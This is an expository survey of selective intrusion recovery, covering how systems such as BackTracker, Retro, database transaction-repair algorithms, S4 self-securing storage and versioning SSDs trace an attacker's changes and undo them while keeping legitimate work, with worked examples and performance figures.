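# Intrusion recovery that undoes an attacker's actions and keeps legitimate changes

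## Why restoring a backup is not enough

Selective intrusion recovery repairs a computer system after a break-in by removing what the intruder did, and whatever followed from it, while keeping the work that legitimate users did in the meantime. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built systems that do this for databases, file storage, operating systems, web applications and groups of connected services. The same problem arises when an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps, makes unwanted changes to files and databases that people also use.

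An administrator who discovers a break-in usually reinstalls the machine and copies the data back from a backup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016) said that this can be enough, but that recovery is usually more involved. If the last backup dates from Monday night, an intruder gets in on Tuesday, and nobody notices until Friday, restoring Monday's copy removes everything the intruder did, but also three days of everybody's work. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* that daily backups would not help, because the administrator still has to go back to the last copy from before the attack. The administrator could instead keep the current data and delete the intruder's files. That saves the work but leaves the attack's indirect effects. If the intruder altered a figure and someone then used it in a calculation,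 the result stays wrong.

According to Kim's *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (2014), the administrators of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux source code, detected a break-in on 28 August 2011 and had the site back online on 3 October. They reinstalled every suspect server and restored the latest backup from before the attack, losing all data added since then. Kim put the break-in 17 days before its discovery, but researchers at the security company ESET later found that the attackers had infected four of the site's servers, two of them possibly for as long as two years (Hackaday, *This Week in Security*, 2024). On those two servers, restoring a backup chosen using the 17-day estimate could have brought back the attackers' changes along with the data.

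### The common procedure

Most of the research systems go through the same five steps.

1. While the machine runs normally, a logger records an action history: the sequence of operations on the system, in enough detail to trace, reverse or repeat them. The system also saves checkpoints, which are copies of some state (a file, a database, a whole disk) to which it can later return.
2. A person or a monitoring tool notices a symptom, such as an altered system file.
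3. The administrator works back from the symptom to the intrusion point, the earliest action that repair must cancel. Often this is the attacker's first network connection.
4. A program follows the history forwards from the intrusion point and lists everything the attack may have influenced.
5. The system repairs the damage.

A recovery system keeps a limited span of history, called the recovery window, and cannot directly repair an intrusion older than the window.

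A small firm's server can serve as an example for the last three steps. After Monday's backup, its action history for the week has nine entries:

1. Tuesday: the web server receives a malicious request from the intruder.
2. Tuesday: the web server starts a command shell, which the intruder now controls.
3. Tuesday: the shell writes `helper`, a backdoor through which the intruder can return.
4. Tuesday: the shell changes the file `prices`, so that a box of paper costs 1 instead of 10.
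5. Wednesday: Alice's invoicing program reads `prices`.
6. Wednesday: Alice's program writes `invoice-A`, which charges 40 for forty boxes of paper instead of 400.
7. Thursday: Bob's invoicing program reads `prices`.
8. Thursday: Bob's program writes `invoice-B`, which is for pens only and is correct.
9. Thursday: Carol's text editor writes `report`, having read nothing that the intruder touched.

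On Friday a colleague sees that Alice's invoice is far too low.

### Walking back from a symptom to its source

Each entry in the history creates a dependency, a recorded link showing that one action or object may have influenced another. A process (a running program) depends on any file it reads, a file depends on any process that writes to it, and a new process depends on the one that started it. Together, these links form a dependency graph.

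*Backtracking Intrusions*, by King and Chen (2003, expanded in 2005), describes BackTracker, a tool that uses such a graph to trace a symptom to its source. BackTracker starts with one suspect, the object that looks wrong, and reads the log from the latest entry to the earliest. If an event could have affected any suspect found so far, the source of that event becomes a suspect too. Each suspect also has a time threshold, after which events that affect it are no longer relevant.

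Starting from `invoice-A`, BackTracker would skip entries 9, 8 and 7 because none of them touched that file. At entry 6 it would add Alice's program with a threshold of 6, because anything the program read after writing the invoice came too late to affect it. It would then add `prices` at entry 5, the shell at entry 4, the web server at entry 2, and the intruder's connection, which is the intrusion point, at entry 1.

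King and Chen tried this on real attackers by leaving a vulnerable machine on the internet as bait. In one case, the symptom was a modified copy of the system's login program. The day's log held 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. The backward walk cut that to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read through. The researchers then filtered out files that processes had read but not written, a few files that nearly every session touches (such as the shell's command history), and small helper processes that only return a result to their parent. This left a graph of 24 objects and 28 events. It showed that the attacker had come in through the web server and downloaded a package of malicious software, and that one of the two researchers had later found the strange file and run it out of curiosity, which replaced the login program.

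Filtering like this may discard a link that mattered. BackTracker also leaves some links out from the start, because it concentrates on events that give an attacker a lot of control, such as writing a file or starting a process, and mostly ignores weak influences. If listing a shared directory counted as a dependency, anyone who listed it would depend on every process that had ever created a file there. Other links never enter the log. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it a week later, BackTracker can trace the damage to the second login but cannot connect that login to the theft, because the intruder remembered the password between visits.

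Recording had an acceptable overhead. On a deliberately overloaded machine, it slowed the work by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of log a day. Analysing that log took three hours at first, and 26 seconds after the researchers moved the events into a database where the program could look up only the relevant ones. Others have since applied the method to company networks. *APTrace* (2020) explains that intruders there may stay hidden for a long time before the main attack, and that ordinary defences fail to locate where the attack began.

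### Working out the damage

BackTracker's backward walk skipped entry 3 because the backdoor did not contribute to the wrong invoice. An administrator who stopped there would leave the intruder a way back in. Finding the backdoor takes a second pass, forwards from the intrusion point, that marks everything that depends on the attack, directly or indirectly. This mark is called taint. Here the taint spreads from the web server to the shell, from the shell to `helper` and `prices`, from `prices` to both invoicing programs, and from those to both invoices, but it does not reach Carol's report.

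Bob's invoice should not be marked. His program opened `prices`, which the intruder had altered, but it used only the line for pens. The link from `prices` to his program is a false dependency, because the alteration did not affect his invoice. If recovery deletes the invoice because of that link, it produces a false positive, a legitimate action wrongly undone. The tool could spare Bob's invoice by ignoring reads of `prices`, but then it would not mark Alice's invoice either, and her wrong total would survive the repair. That would be a false negative, an effect of the attack that recovery misses. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) leaves the choice to the administrator, with policies that range from conservative (nearly every interaction spreads taint) to optimistic (some interactions do not).

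A more detailed log makes the dilemma less severe. If the logger had recorded which line each program used, Bob's invoice would not have been marked as suspect. King and Chen mention a version of this remedy that tracks blocks of a file instead of whole files, but they note that finer records are harder to keep and may slow the machine further.

They thought the forward pass was much the harder of the two. The system reads the password file at every login, so if an intruder changes that file, every later session becomes tainted, and so does every file changed in those sessions. An intruder who knows how the tool works can get the same result on purpose by touching every file on the machine.

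### Three kinds of repair

The simplest repair is to roll everything back to a checkpoint that predates the break-in, which requires no dependency graph. The firm's machine returns to its Monday state, without the backdoor and with paper at 10, but Alice, Bob and Carol have to redo the work they have done since.

A more careful repair removes whatever is tainted and keeps the rest, as Taser does for files. It deletes `helper` and both invoices, restores Monday's version of `prices` and keeps Carol's report. Bob loses a correct invoice. Alice's invoice contained the intruder's number and could not stay as it was, but deleting it also discards her valid record of what the customer ordered. When nearly everything is tainted, as in the password-file case, this repair loses almost as much as a full rollback.

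The remaining option is to run the affected legitimate work again. The simplest way is to restore Monday's checkpoint and repeat everything that legitimate users did since, leaving out the intruder's actions. Kim dismisses this as impractical for old attacks, because an intrusion found after a month would require a month of replay. Kim's own system, Retro, uses selective re-execution, which repeats only the legitimate actions whose inputs changed once the attack was removed. It restores `prices`, runs Alice's program again with the order she originally entered, and gets an invoice for 400. For Bob's program, it can compare the price of pens before and after the repair, find no difference, and leave his invoice alone. If it detected only that the file had changed, it would run Bob's program again and produce the same invoice, so a false dependency uses extra computing time but loses no legitimate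 work.

Re-running actions can also cause problems. Suppose Alice had noticed the price of 1 on Wednesday, assumed it was a typo and changed it to 12. In the repaired history the price was always 10, so she might never have changed it. Her edit is a replay conflict, a legitimate action that cannot be sensibly repeated in the repaired history. No program can determine from the log whether she wanted the price to be 12 or only wanted to correct the mistake, so someone has to ask her.

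The three repairs also cannot undo an external effect, which is one that has already left the system. If Alice e-mailed her invoice on Wednesday, the customer has it. The firm can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it cannot erase. In this case, it would send a correction notice with the right total.

| | Roll everything back | Remove whatever is tainted | Re-run affected work |
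| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | gone | gone | gone |
| Price of paper | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alice's invoice | lost | lost | kept, now 400 |
| Bob's invoice | lost | lost (false positive) | kept |
| Carol's report | lost | kept | kept |
| Invoice already e-mailed | still wrong | still wrong | still wrong, but the re-run supplies the right total |

### Two shared assumptions

Nearly all these systems depend on someone detecting the attack in time. Taser and Retro, for example, both start from an alarm raised by a person or a separate tool. That alarm must at least come within the recovery window. Kim and colleagues concede that an intruder who knew about Retro could break in and then do as little as possible until the system deleted its oldest logs to make room. They answer that this would slow attackers down a great deal, and that an administrator might still undo whatever the intruder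 did later. Even within the window, delay makes repair harder, because an attack with wide effects affects more legitimate work each day, which leads to more re-running and more conflicts.

On current figures, the assumption looks reasonable for ordinary crime but doubtful for espionage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the security firm Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, and a history kept for that long would have missed the start of at least half of those espionage cases. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days.

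The other assumption is that the attacker cannot alter the recorded history. Goel and colleagues assume that the attack does not corrupt Taser's logger. Kim and colleagues assume that the intruder does not tamper with the checkpoints, the logs, or the kernel, the core of the operating system, which does the recording. BackTracker's designers protected the log from intruders by running the whole monitored system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the logger outside it. But an intruder who took over the virtual machine's kernel could still act without leaving a usable trace, because the logger would go on recording system calls that no longer had their usual meaning.

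Attackers target the means of recovery. Ransomware groups lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, and Kutscher describes them deleting backups from cloud storage so that the victim must pay or rebuild. An action history kept on the same machine or under the same administrator's password would be just as exposed, so protected version history has the storage device itself keep old versions where a hijacked operating system cannot overwrite them.

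## Removing malicious transactions from a database

A database already records some of the information that selective recovery needs. It groups reads and writes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all, and it logs every change they make. A bank transfer, for instance, is one transaction, so a crash halfway through cannot take money from one account without adding it to the other. When a transaction finishes, the database commits it, which means that the result will survive a crash and other transactions can rely on it.

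A database can roll back a transaction that has not yet committed by restoring the old values from its log. After the transaction commits, ordinary rollback no longer works, because other transactions may have read the new values and committed results of their own. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) points out that the usual safeguards do little to prevent an attacker's transaction from committing. Access controls do not stop an insider, or an outsider using an insider's account, and the rules that reject impossible data will accept a salary that is plausible but wrong.

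The usual remedy is point-in-time recovery, in which the administrator loads a backup and replays the log up to just before the bad transaction. Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006), in *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions*, describe the drawbacks. The database is unavailable during recovery, and all later transactions are "de-committed". On a busy system, someone may have to resubmit thousands of transactions, often by hand, and some may give different results the second time.

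### Finding the affected transactions

To keep most of that work, a recovery program has to know which transactions used the attacker's data. One transaction reads from another if it reads a value that the other wrote and that nobody overwrote in between. Bai, Yu and Liu (2008), in *TRACE*, give a formal version. Let R(T) be the items that a transaction T reads and W(S) the items that an earlier transaction S writes, and let X be everything that other transactions wrote between the two. Then T depends on S if

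(W(S) − X) ∩ R(T) ≠ ∅

In words, at least one value that S wrote was still in place when T read it.

The affected transactions are the legitimate ones that read from a malicious transaction, the ones that read from those, and so on. Together they form a transitive closure. Jajodia and colleagues based their repair algorithms on it and published them again in the journal article *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002).

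Suppose a database has four items, A, B, C and D, and runs five transactions. T1 is malicious and adds 900 to A. T2 adds a tenth of A to B, T3 adds 5 to C, T4 copies B to D, and T5 sets B to 70 without reading B.

| | Reads | Writes | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| T1 (malicious) | A | A | 1000 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| T2 | A, B | B | 1000 | 150 | 20 | 0 |
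| T3 | C | C | 1000 | 150 | 25 | 0 |
| T4 | B | D | 1000 | 150 | 25 | 150 |
| T5 | nothing | B | 1000 | 70 | 25 | 150 |

T2 is affected because it read A from T1, and T4 is affected because it read B from T2. T3 and T5 are unaffected. Removing T1, T2 and T4 gives A=100, B=70, C=25 and D=0.

This state contains nothing from the attacker, but it also lacks the legitimate work of T2 and T4. If the database reruns them in their original places, T2 adds 10 rather than 100 to B, which makes 60. T4 copies the 60 to D, and T5 then sets B to 70 as before, so the final state differs only in D, which is 60 instead of 0. Rerunning T2 and T4 after T5 would give a different result, because T2 would raise B from 70 to 80 and T4 would copy the 80.

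### Repair with the database stopped

The simplest algorithm of Jajodia and colleagues needs the log, a list of the malicious transactions, and a record of what each transaction read. It makes three passes and does not re-run any transactions.

1. It scans the log to find out which transactions committed, and in what order.
2. It goes through them in that order, keeping a list of dirty items. If a transaction is malicious, everything it wrote goes on the list. If a legitimate transaction read an item on the list, the algorithm marks that transaction as suspect and adds everything it wrote.
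3. It undoes the malicious and suspect transactions by putting back the earlier values.

A two-pass version combines the first two steps by holding each transaction's writes in memory until the scan reaches its commit record. Both versions require transactions to commit in the order in which they effectively ran. Most commercial databases of the time ensured this by making each transaction keep its locks on the data until it finished. To respect commitment, the repair issues new transactions that write the old values back instead of erasing anything.

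In the example, the dirty list starts with A, then gains B and then D. T5 makes a blind write, which replaces a value without reading it first, and the published algorithms of Jajodia and colleagues assume that transactions never do this. The assumption keeps the algorithm simple, because any legitimate transaction that overwrites a dirty item must have read it, so that transaction is suspect too and the item stays dirty until the repair. The algorithm would correctly leave T5 unmarked, but it would then restore B to 50, its value before T2, and erase the 70 that T5 wrote. (T4's write to D is also blind, but it does no harm because no other transaction writes D.) The researchers say that their second method, which reorders the history, can be adapted to blind writes, but they do not give the details.

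Lomet and colleagues instead treat every update as a read, to be safe, because their database's log does not record whether an update used the old value. T5 then appears to have read B from T2, so the repair removes T5, which is a false positive.

| Repair | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-in-time recovery to just before T1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Remove affected work, counting every write as a read | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
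| Remove affected work, recognising T5's blind write | 100 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Remove T1 and re-run T2 and T4 in place | 100 | 70 | 25 | 60 |

### Reordering the history to save more transactions

Removal by dependency discards a transaction that read a dirty item even if the attack didn't change what the transaction did. Suppose T3 had added 5 to A instead of C. It would have read 1000 and written 1005, so the algorithm would undo it, even though adding 5 was correct regardless of what the attacker had done to A. *Rewriting Histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) describes a way to save such transactions by reordering the recorded history so that the malicious transaction comes at the end, and then removing the end. In this example, A would finish at 105.

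The rearranged history must lead to the same final state as the real one, since otherwise the repair would start from a state that the database is not in. The 2001 technical report by Jajodia and colleagues sets out the rules for each move. A transaction can move past a group of later ones if none of them reads anything it writes. The researchers prove that this rule alone saves exactly the same transactions as removal by dependency. A second rule can save more by letting a legitimate transaction move ahead of a malicious or affected one if both orders always give the same result, as with two additions to the same account.

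Moving a transaction can change the values it reads, so the algorithm attaches the values it originally read. The technical report calls these values a fix. In one of its examples, a malicious transaction adds 100 to x and takes 20 from y, but only if u is above 10. One legitimate transaction then subtracts 20 from u, and another adds 10 to x and 30 to z. If u starts at 30, x at 0 and y at 50, the attack takes effect, and x ends at 110 and y at 30. If the malicious transaction were moved to the end without a fix, it would read u as 10 and do nothing. With a fix of u=30, it makes the same changes as it did originally, and the final state is the same.

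The algorithm can then remove the malicious transaction in one of two ways. It can run a compensating transaction, which takes 100 from x and gives 20 back to y. Or it can restore the old values of x and y from the log and then rerun only the line of the second legitimate transaction that adds 10 to x, because restoring x erased that addition. Either way, x ends at 10 and y at 50, and the database keeps the changes from both legitimate transactions.

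A fix can also rule out a move that would otherwise be safe. In another example from the technical report, x is 100 and y is 150. The first transaction adds 100 to x if y is above 200, and otherwise doubles x. The second adds 100 to y. The third subtracts 10 from x if y is above 200, and otherwise halves x. If the first and third read the same y, they would either add and subtract or double and halve, so their order would not matter. But the first read 150 and the third read 250. Doubling and then subtracting gives 190, while subtracting and then doubling gives 180, so the third transaction cannot move ahead of the first. The rule therefore requires both orders to give the same result for every value the fix could hold and every starting state in which the original order can run.

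The algorithm uses two more rules to simplify the history. It can drop a transaction if a later one produces the same final state without it, and it can drop a pair of transactions if the later one exactly cancels the earlier one.

This method requires the code and inputs of each transaction, because the log alone does not show that a change from 1000 to 1005 was an addition of 5. It works best for a bank or an order system, where every transaction runs one of a few fixed programs and someone can work out in advance which pairs may swap places. If the repair restores old values, each statement in a program must also change only one item, and a transaction may change each item only once.

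Some legitimate transactions cannot be moved at all. Suppose an attacker deposits money into an account and the owner then withdraws more than the account held before the deposit. Without the false deposit, the withdrawal would push the balance below zero, which the bank forbids. This is called a replay conflict. Jajodia and colleagues suggest, as future research, letting the repaired database break such rules within a limit, for example by allowing an overdraft of up to 5,000. The withdrawal could then stay, but the bank would need to decide what to do about the overdraft.

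Reordering also cannot save T2 and T4 in the earlier example. The amounts they wrote came from the attacker's figure, so those amounts must be recalculated.

### The cost of recording reads

Databases normally log what a transaction wrote but not what it read, because recovery from a crash needs only the writes. Lomet and colleagues added read logging to Immortal DB, an experimental database built into Microsoft's SQL Server that keeps every old version of each record with the time it was written. The system collects each transaction's reads in memory and logs them as a single entry just before the transaction commits. It does not record when in the transaction each read happened. The researchers consider a transaction that has read any invalid data to be entirely invalid, including anything it wrote before that read.

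When a transaction searches part of a table, the system can log the range it searched instead of every record in it. A range also covers records that an attacker inserts or deletes. If an attacker adds a fake order dated in March, a program that totals the March orders depends on the attack even though no genuine order has changed. The database keeps old versions of its records, so the system can repair it without loading a backup. It hides the invalid versions so that queries find the last valid ones.

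Jajodia and colleagues propose getting the same information from the code of the transactions, with less overhead. They tried this on TPC-C, a standard test that imitates a wholesale supplier. The transaction that enters an order takes the numbers of the warehouse, district, customer and products as input, and these determine which tax rates, discount, prices and stock levels it will read. The system therefore only has to store the inputs and can derive the reads from a template. The researchers worked out templates for all five types of transaction in TPC-C, which shows that the approach is feasible but not how fast it is. If a transaction chooses its records according to other data in the database, a template based on inputs alone has to name a larger set that is sure to contain them. The repair then still removes all the damage, but it may also undo transactions that the attack did not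 affect.

*Design, Implementation, and Evaluation of A Repairable Database Management System*, by Chiueh and Pilania, describes Phoenix, which they built on the open-source database PostgreSQL. Phoenix saves the dependencies between transactions as they run, and uses the ordinary database log to undo those affected by the attack. On TPC-C, it lengthened response times by less than 5% and reduced the number of transactions per second by less than 8%, a modest overhead for a database that may never be attacked. Repair was at least ten times faster than by hand. However, Phoenix undoes affected transactions without reordering them, so a legitimate transaction that added 5 to a corrupted balance would still be lost.

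### Repairing while people keep working

Stopping the database to repair it can shut a business down, which may be all the attacker wanted. Jajodia and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that runs while the database stays in use. A repair manager reads the log forward from the attack while new transactions are still being added to the end. When it reaches a malicious or affected transaction, it adds to the dirty list the items that transaction wrote and submits a new transaction to restore them. Ordinary transactions cannot read an item while it is on the list.

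When an item is cleaned, the repair manager records the current position in the log. If it later reaches a transaction that read the item but began before that point, it undoes that transaction too, because the transaction may have read the value from before the repair. The manager also has to detect when the repair is complete, which is hard because the log keeps growing. In *ODAM*, Luenam and Liu turned this approach into a working tool for a commercial database.

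The weakness is that damage can spread faster than the manager finds it. Suppose the repair starts just after T4 has committed. While the manager is still handling T1, B is not yet on the dirty list, so a new transaction can read the 150 and copy it elsewhere. *The Design and Implementation of a Self-Healing Database System*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, presents ITDB, a prototype designed to detect attacks, contain them and repair the damage without stopping the database. Bai and colleagues criticize ITDB for this weakness and add that logging reads slows it down considerably. They also say that designs that keep a full dependency graph, such as Phoenix, have to stop the database for repairs.

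Late detection makes containment harder still. In *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, Liu and Jajodia explain that detectors, especially those that look for unusual behaviour, need time to be accurate. By the time they detect an attack, it is partly too late to confine the damage, so Liu and Jajodia propose confining it in several phases.

TRACE, by Bai, Yu and Liu, does this in PostgreSQL. As soon as an alarm identifies the malicious transaction, TRACE blocks every record changed since that transaction committed. Older records remain available. In the example, it would block A, B, C and D at once, although C is clean. It then works through a table showing which earlier transactions each change drew on, releases C when it finds no connection to T1, and repairs the damaged records from their older versions. Transactions that only read do not have to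 wait, because the database can give them an older version. To build the table, TRACE attaches a short mark to each record identifying the transaction that last changed it, instead of logging reads. Its designers report almost no slowdown in normal use.

Blocking first and checking later stops the damage from spreading, but it also keeps people from using good data. This problem grows with the delay in detection. In a shop's database, two weeks of sales (Mandiant's median delay) could touch nearly every stock record. Until TRACE had checked those records, it would block most of the ones the shop uses every day, at least for transactions that need to change them.

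Other designs are meant to limit damage from the start. Liu's *Architectures for Intrusion Tolerant Database Systems* proposes four designs. The first finds and repairs damage, and the second can also isolate an attack from the main database. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (Felemban, Javed and colleagues, 2018) divides the data into partitions for the same purpose. Rhujittawiwat, Ravan and colleagues (2021) focus on repair, and object that replaying all the legitimate work keeps the database unavailable until the replay finishes. They instead use a dependency graph and provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from.

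### Dependencies that the database cannot see

T5 set B to 70 without reading it, so every method that recognises blind writes would keep it. But a clerk might have typed 70 after seeing B displayed as 150 and thinking it far too high. The log would then contain a read-only query and, some minutes later, a write that read nothing, with no record that one led to the other. If the screen had shown the correct figure, 60, the clerk might have left it alone, in which case keeping the 70 would be a false negative.

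Programs create the same gap. A web shop may read a price in one transaction, keep it in memory while the customer fills in a form, and write it into an order in a second transaction. If an attacker had changed the price, the order is wrong, but the second transaction never read the price from the database. An AI agent that queries a database and later acts on the answer leaves a similar gap. The read log in Immortal DB would not help with any of these cases, because Lomet and colleagues leave out transactions that only read. They reason that such transactions cannot make data invalid, which is true inside the database, but leaving them out means the log does not record what the clerk or the program saw.

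A recovery tool could assume that everything a user writes depends on everything that user read earlier in the session. This would catch the clerk's correction, but it would also taint everything else a user wrote in the session after reading a single corrupted record. The alternative is to record more than the database. Warp does this for web applications by combining a time-travel database, which can restore earlier versions of its rows, with a history of the application and the user's browser.

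People also act on what they read in ways that leave no later entry, for example by shipping goods or turning down a loan. Jajodia and colleagues accept that someone has to correct the results by hand, and note that the administrator can at least use the set of affected transactions to see which customers to contact. They expect this set to be small in many cases, even when an attack has gone unnoticed for a long time, because an attack that affects many transactions leaves more evidence and is easier to detect. This is doubtful for the attacks that worried them most. Their introduction describes intruders who do damage little by little, while legitimate users spread it through the database for a long time before anyone notices.

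## Storage that keeps old versions out of an intruder's reach

The database repairs all depend on a log, which is normally a file on a disk. An intruder with administrator rights can change that file, because an ordinary disk carries out any write the operating system sends. The disk keeps no copy of the data it overwrites. The intruder can also alter file dates and the reference copies that tamper-detection programs use. Some file systems save old versions of files automatically, but they run inside the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass them.

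In 2000, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed in *Self-Securing Storage* that the storage device itself keep the history instead. Their prototype, S4, is a storage server that runs its own software on its own hardware and treats every request as possibly hostile. It logs each request and keeps every version of every file for a guaranteed period, which sets the recovery window. An intruder who controls the host computer can still change or delete current files, but cannot erase the old versions or shorten the period. Doing either requires separate access, such as a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key. The design assumes that the device is harder to break into than the host, which is plausible because the device does one job and accepts only a few simple commands.

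S4 saves a version at every change, a policy called comprehensive versioning. Many other systems save one only when a program closes a file. On those systems, an intruder could store attack tools in an open file and empty it before closing it, so no saved version would contain the tools.

### One overwrite and its repair

Suppose the small firm's server keeps its files on S4, and the intruder changes the price of paper in `prices` from 10 to 1 at 14:05 on Tuesday.

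1. The server sends S4 a write request. S4 puts the new contents in free space on the disk, so the block containing the old price survives.
2. S4 adds a journal entry that points to both the old and the new block, and makes the new one current.
3. S4 records the request in its audit log, with the machine and user account it came from.
4. The intruder sets the file's date back to Monday and deletes some lines from the web server's log. S4 keeps the versions from before these changes too, so the attempt to hide the attack creates more evidence of it.
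5. On Friday, the administrator asks for `prices` as it stood at 14:04 on Tuesday and tells S4 to copy that version forward. It becomes the newest version, with paper at 10.

The intruder's version stays in the history, so the administrator can return the server to service first and investigate later. If the repair is wrong, the administrator can reverse it in the same way.

Restoring a whole server takes longer. Strunk, Goodson and colleagues (2002), in *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage*, replayed six days of activity from a file server used by about 30 researchers, then returned the files to their original state. They had to restore only 362 files, because most of the changed files were temporary. This took about three and a half minutes when S4's audit log listed the changed files, and 55 minutes with a standard program that compared the attributes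 of every file. An intruder could have misled that program by falsifying file dates.

### How many days of history fit

The length of the recovery window depends on two quantities:

recovery window in days = space for history ÷ data changed per day

Strunk and colleagues estimated how long a disk could keep old versions if 10 GB, a fifth of its 50 GB, were set aside for them. In one published study, each file server received about 143 MB of writes a day, which would fill that space in about 70 days. A file system shared by a dozen researchers received 110 MB a day, which would fill it in about 90 days. In a study of Windows computers, the figure was 1 GB a day, which would fill it in 10 days.

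The researchers estimated that S4 could keep five times as much history, or between 50 and 470 days, if it compressed old versions and stored only the differences between them. S4 did not yet store differences, and the estimate was based on a week of daily copies of the researchers' own program code. Photographs and video, which are usually compressed already, would gain much less.

The same formula gives the space needed for a chosen window. Covering 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage cases, takes 122 GB of history for a server that changes 1 GB a day and about 12 TB for one that changes 100 GB a day.

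S4 was about as fast as ordinary file servers in two tests, one imitating a mail server and the other compiling a program. The audit log slowed these tests by 1% to 3%. Clearing out expired versions cut performance by about half in the worst case, but most of that loss came from the way S4 lays out data on the disk, which would need cleaning even without a history. In the researchers' example, the history filled another 20% of the disk and raised the performance loss from cleaning from 43% to 53%. They estimated that the protection slowed S4 by less than 13% in total, and expected that S4 could do much of the cleaning while idle.

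### Shrinking the record of changes

The estimates above count only the contents of files. Each version also needs metadata, such as the file's size, its dates and the location of its blocks on the disk. When a program adds one line to a long file, a conventional versioning system saves the changed block, a new copy of the file's index record, and often a new copy of a block that lists the locations of other blocks. *Metadata Efficiency in Versioning File Systems* (Soules, Goodson and colleagues, 2003) reports that old metadata took up as much space on average as old data, which halved the recovery window.

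Their Comprehensive Versioning File System, CVFS, stores one full copy of a file's current metadata and a short journal entry for each change. To find an earlier version, it starts from the current metadata and undoes the changes, newest first. This would be slow for a file with thousands of versions, so CVFS occasionally saves a full checkpoint of the metadata and starts from the first one after the version it needs. The researchers set the checkpoint frequency to keep the delay to about 150 milliseconds.

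CVFS stores directories in a multiversion b-tree, a sorted index that holds both current and past entries. Each entry records when it was valid. If the intruder creates `helper` on Tuesday and the administrator deletes it on Friday, the tree needs only one entry with those two times. `helper` would appear only in listings of the directory as of a time between those two.

Soules and colleagues tested both methods on recorded traffic from two university file servers.

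| | Carnegie Mellon, one month | Harvard, one week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old file contents | 123.4 GB | 74.5 GB |
| Old metadata, conventional system | 152.1 GB | 36.6 GB |
| Old metadata, CVFS | 4.2 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Reduction in total space for history | 54% | 32% |

At Carnegie Mellon, the same disk could therefore hold history for slightly more than twice as long. At Harvard, the gain was about half as large, because metadata made up less of the total there and each write replaced more data.

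Hourly snapshots would have reduced the space taken by old file contents at Carnegie Mellon from 123.4 GB to 49.7 GB. But they would have kept only about one version for every 21 changes, and an intruder could have added and deleted tools between two snapshots.

### Filling the history with junk

An intruder who cannot delete old versions can try to fill the space reserved for them. S4's test machines shared a 100-megabit network, which can carry 10 GB in less than 15 minutes. At that speed, junk writes could use up space meant to last for weeks.

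Strunk and colleagues considered and rejected three ways for the device to respond when space runs out. If it deletes the oldest versions, the intruder can force it to delete the good copies from before the attack. If it stops saving versions, those copies survive, but the administrator can no longer see what the intruder did next or separate it from later legitimate work. If it refuses further changes, nobody can use the system.

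S4's designers instead proposed that the device look for suspicious rates of writing and slow down the machine responsible, giving an administrator time to step in while other users keep working. In their 2002 report, they also proposed limiting each user's average rate of writing. They did not expect this to solve the problem completely. If the space still fills up, an administrator has to delete part of the history by hand. A legitimate program that suddenly writes a lot of data, such as a video editor, could also trigger the slowdown.

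As with Retro, intruders can try to outlast the recovery window by making small changes until the good versions expire. They can also keep their tools in the host's memory, where the storage device can't record them, though a restart would erase the tools.

### Drives that resist ransomware

Much of the recent work uses solid-state drives, which already keep old versions for a while. Their flash memory cannot overwrite a small piece of data without first erasing the large block around it. The drive therefore writes the new data elsewhere, marks the old copy as invalid and erases it later, in a process called garbage collection. It can keep a history just by postponing that erasure. Software on the drive's own processor manages this process, out of the operating system's reach.

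A ransomware victim who still has an unencrypted old version of the data does not have to pay for the decryption key. An early design, FlashGuard, keeps any data that the host reads and then overwrites, because ransomware has to read a file before encrypting it. A later design, TimeSSD, keeps all versions for a set period, according to *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025).

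Zhu, Stillman and colleagues, in *Enabling Secure and Efficient Data Loss Prevention with a Retention-aware Versioning SSD* (2025), found that earlier versioning SSDs often erased recent versions while older ones were still taking up space. Losing even part of a file can make the rest useless, as when a PDF loses its header. Their design, LAST, records the order in which data became obsolete and erases it in that order. In tests with an emulated drive, it kept history for 52.6 days on average and increased response times by 1.5%. That is much longer than the median of 14 days that Mandiant reports for discovering an intrusion, but less than half its median for espionage. According to the university's announcement, *FIU researcher develops storage-based cybersecurity system to recover data after cyberattacks*, Zhu has been discussing with companies how to bring the technology to market.

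Putting all the versioning software on the drive creates another risk, because a flaw in it could let an attacker delete the history. In *Timelock Drive*, Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues (2026) moved almost all of this software back to the host and left only a small checker in front of the drive. They proved mathematically that the checker, which has about 400 lines of code, enforces its rules.

When the host saves a version, it can lock the blocks so that they can't be overwritten until, for example, 90 days after the host releases them. The host normally releases a block after saving a newer version. An intruder who takes over the host can release every block immediately, but must then wait 90 days to overwrite any of them. The host normally locks new versions once an hour, so a recovery may also lose up to an hour of work from before the attack. In tests, the checker added 0.4% to running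 time.

Ordinary backups often fail against ransomware. Rosenblum and colleagues cite surveys in which 95% of the organisations hit said the attackers had tried to damage their backups. About two-thirds of those attempts succeeded.

Owners cannot easily add such protection to existing drives because it usually means changing the manufacturer's software. In *SxSSD*, Dafoe and Chen (2026) describe a drive that accepts new storage rules from a trusted application after checking the application's credentials. They used it to add ransomware recovery without changing the drive's basic software. Their prototype, also tested in an emulator, had an overhead of 3.74%.

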